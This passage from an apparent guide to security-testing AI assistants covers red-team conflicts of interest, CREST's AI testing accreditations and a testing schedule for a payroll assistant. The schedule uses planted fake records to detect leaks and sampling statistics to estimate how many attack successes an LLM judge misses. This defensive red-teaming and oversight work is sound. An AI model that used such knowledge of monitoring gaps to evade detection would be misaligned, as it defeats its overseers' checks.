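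Conflicts of interest affect people at least as much as tools. An outside tester may want another contract, and an internal tester may have colleagues waiting to launch the product. Microsoft's red team tests Microsoft's products. The red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, but both work for the company that wants to sell the product. The research has similar conflicts. Dreadnode runs the platform on which automation did so well, and Lin and colleagues received an unrestricted gift from OpenAI.

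### Accrediting the testers

A company that wants outside testers needs a way to tell specialists from firms that only claim expertise. In the summer of 2026, CREST launched two accreditations that are easy to confuse.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| What it certifies | The provider uses AI responsibly in its own testing | The provider can test its clients' AI systems |
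| Typical question | Who checks what the provider's AI reports? | Can the provider test prompts, retrieval, memory and tools? |

The payroll assistant needs a tester with the Security Testing of AI accreditation. A firm that has never tried a prompt injection could hold the other accreditation for using AI responsibly to scan office networks.

CREST offers AI-Enabled Penetration Testing as an optional addition to its existing accreditation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, the addition is covered by CREST's complaints and discipline process, so a client can complain to CREST if a provider passes off unchecked AI output as expert work. Professional Security lists the first ten firms to receive the accreditation.

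IoT Insider reports that, for Security Testing of AI, CREST assesses a provider's technical expertise, methods and governance. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says that the testing covers the whole path a real attack would take, including data sources, plugins and the other systems that an AI system's output affects. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) announced a similar accreditation programme for AI testers, due to begin by the third quarter of 2026.

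These schemes certify the testing firm, not the assistant. An accredited firm can miss an attack, or it can correctly report that a system has many weaknesses. Before hiring a firm, the company could also ask how often the firm's testers find weaknesses planted in a comparable system. Their success rate would reveal more about their skill than a description of their methods.

### A working arrangement for the payroll assistant

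The company can leave the repetitive work to tools and save people's time for decisions and surprises. The intervals in the table are illustrative.

| When | What the tools do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or data sources | Check permissions, then rerun every attack that has ever worked, with variations | Investigate any failed check or reported success |
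| Every week | Run an adaptive attacker with a fixed number of attempts | Read every reported success and a sample of the other transcripts |
| A new tool or data source, a new kind of attack, or a real incident | Repeat the tests with new goals | Revise the threat model before the assistant goes back into use |
| Every three months | Supply logs and past results | Two outside testers work separately for several weeks |

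To detect leaks of payroll data, the company plants fake records and has a program search for them in everything that leaves the system. Before each run, the program sends a fake record out by every route to confirm that the alarm works. A text search would miss a salary that the model wrote out in words, so someone should also read a sample of outgoing messages.

The assistant that searches public manuals needs a language model as its judge, because a wrong answer leaves no such trace. Suppose the assistant faces 500 attacks, and at most 10 are allowed to succeed. The judge reports 6 successes, and a person confirms 4 of them. The assistant can pass only if the judge missed no more than 6 successes among the other 494 attacks.

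If someone reads a random 100 of those 494 transcripts and finds no missed successes, the company can be 95% confident only that the judge missed no more than 13. The total could therefore be as high as 17, well over the limit. To rule out more than 6 missed successes with the same confidence, someone has to read about 170 transcripts and find none, which takes nearly six hours at two minutes each.

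The calculation assumes that the reader makes no mistakes. The company can check this by mixing a few known successes into the sample without telling the reader which they are. If the reader misses one, someone else should reread the sample. The company has to draw a new sample whenever the model, the prompts or the attack method changes.

The two outside testers should not see each other's findings until both have finished, because the overlap between their lists helps to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one finds 8 flaws, the other finds 6, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Together they found 11, so about 5 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low, because a flaw that is easy for one tester to find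 is usually easy for the other.

The director signs the verdict after consulting staff representatives. After a small change to a prompt, the head of security can renew the verdict if every automated check passes and the director has authorised this in writing. Adding a new tool or data source always requires the director's decision. The outside testers send their reports straight to the director so the project manager can't soften them first, and the company pays the testers the same fee whatever they find. If the project manager wants to launch before the testers finish, the director must approve that in writing and record which tests are missing.
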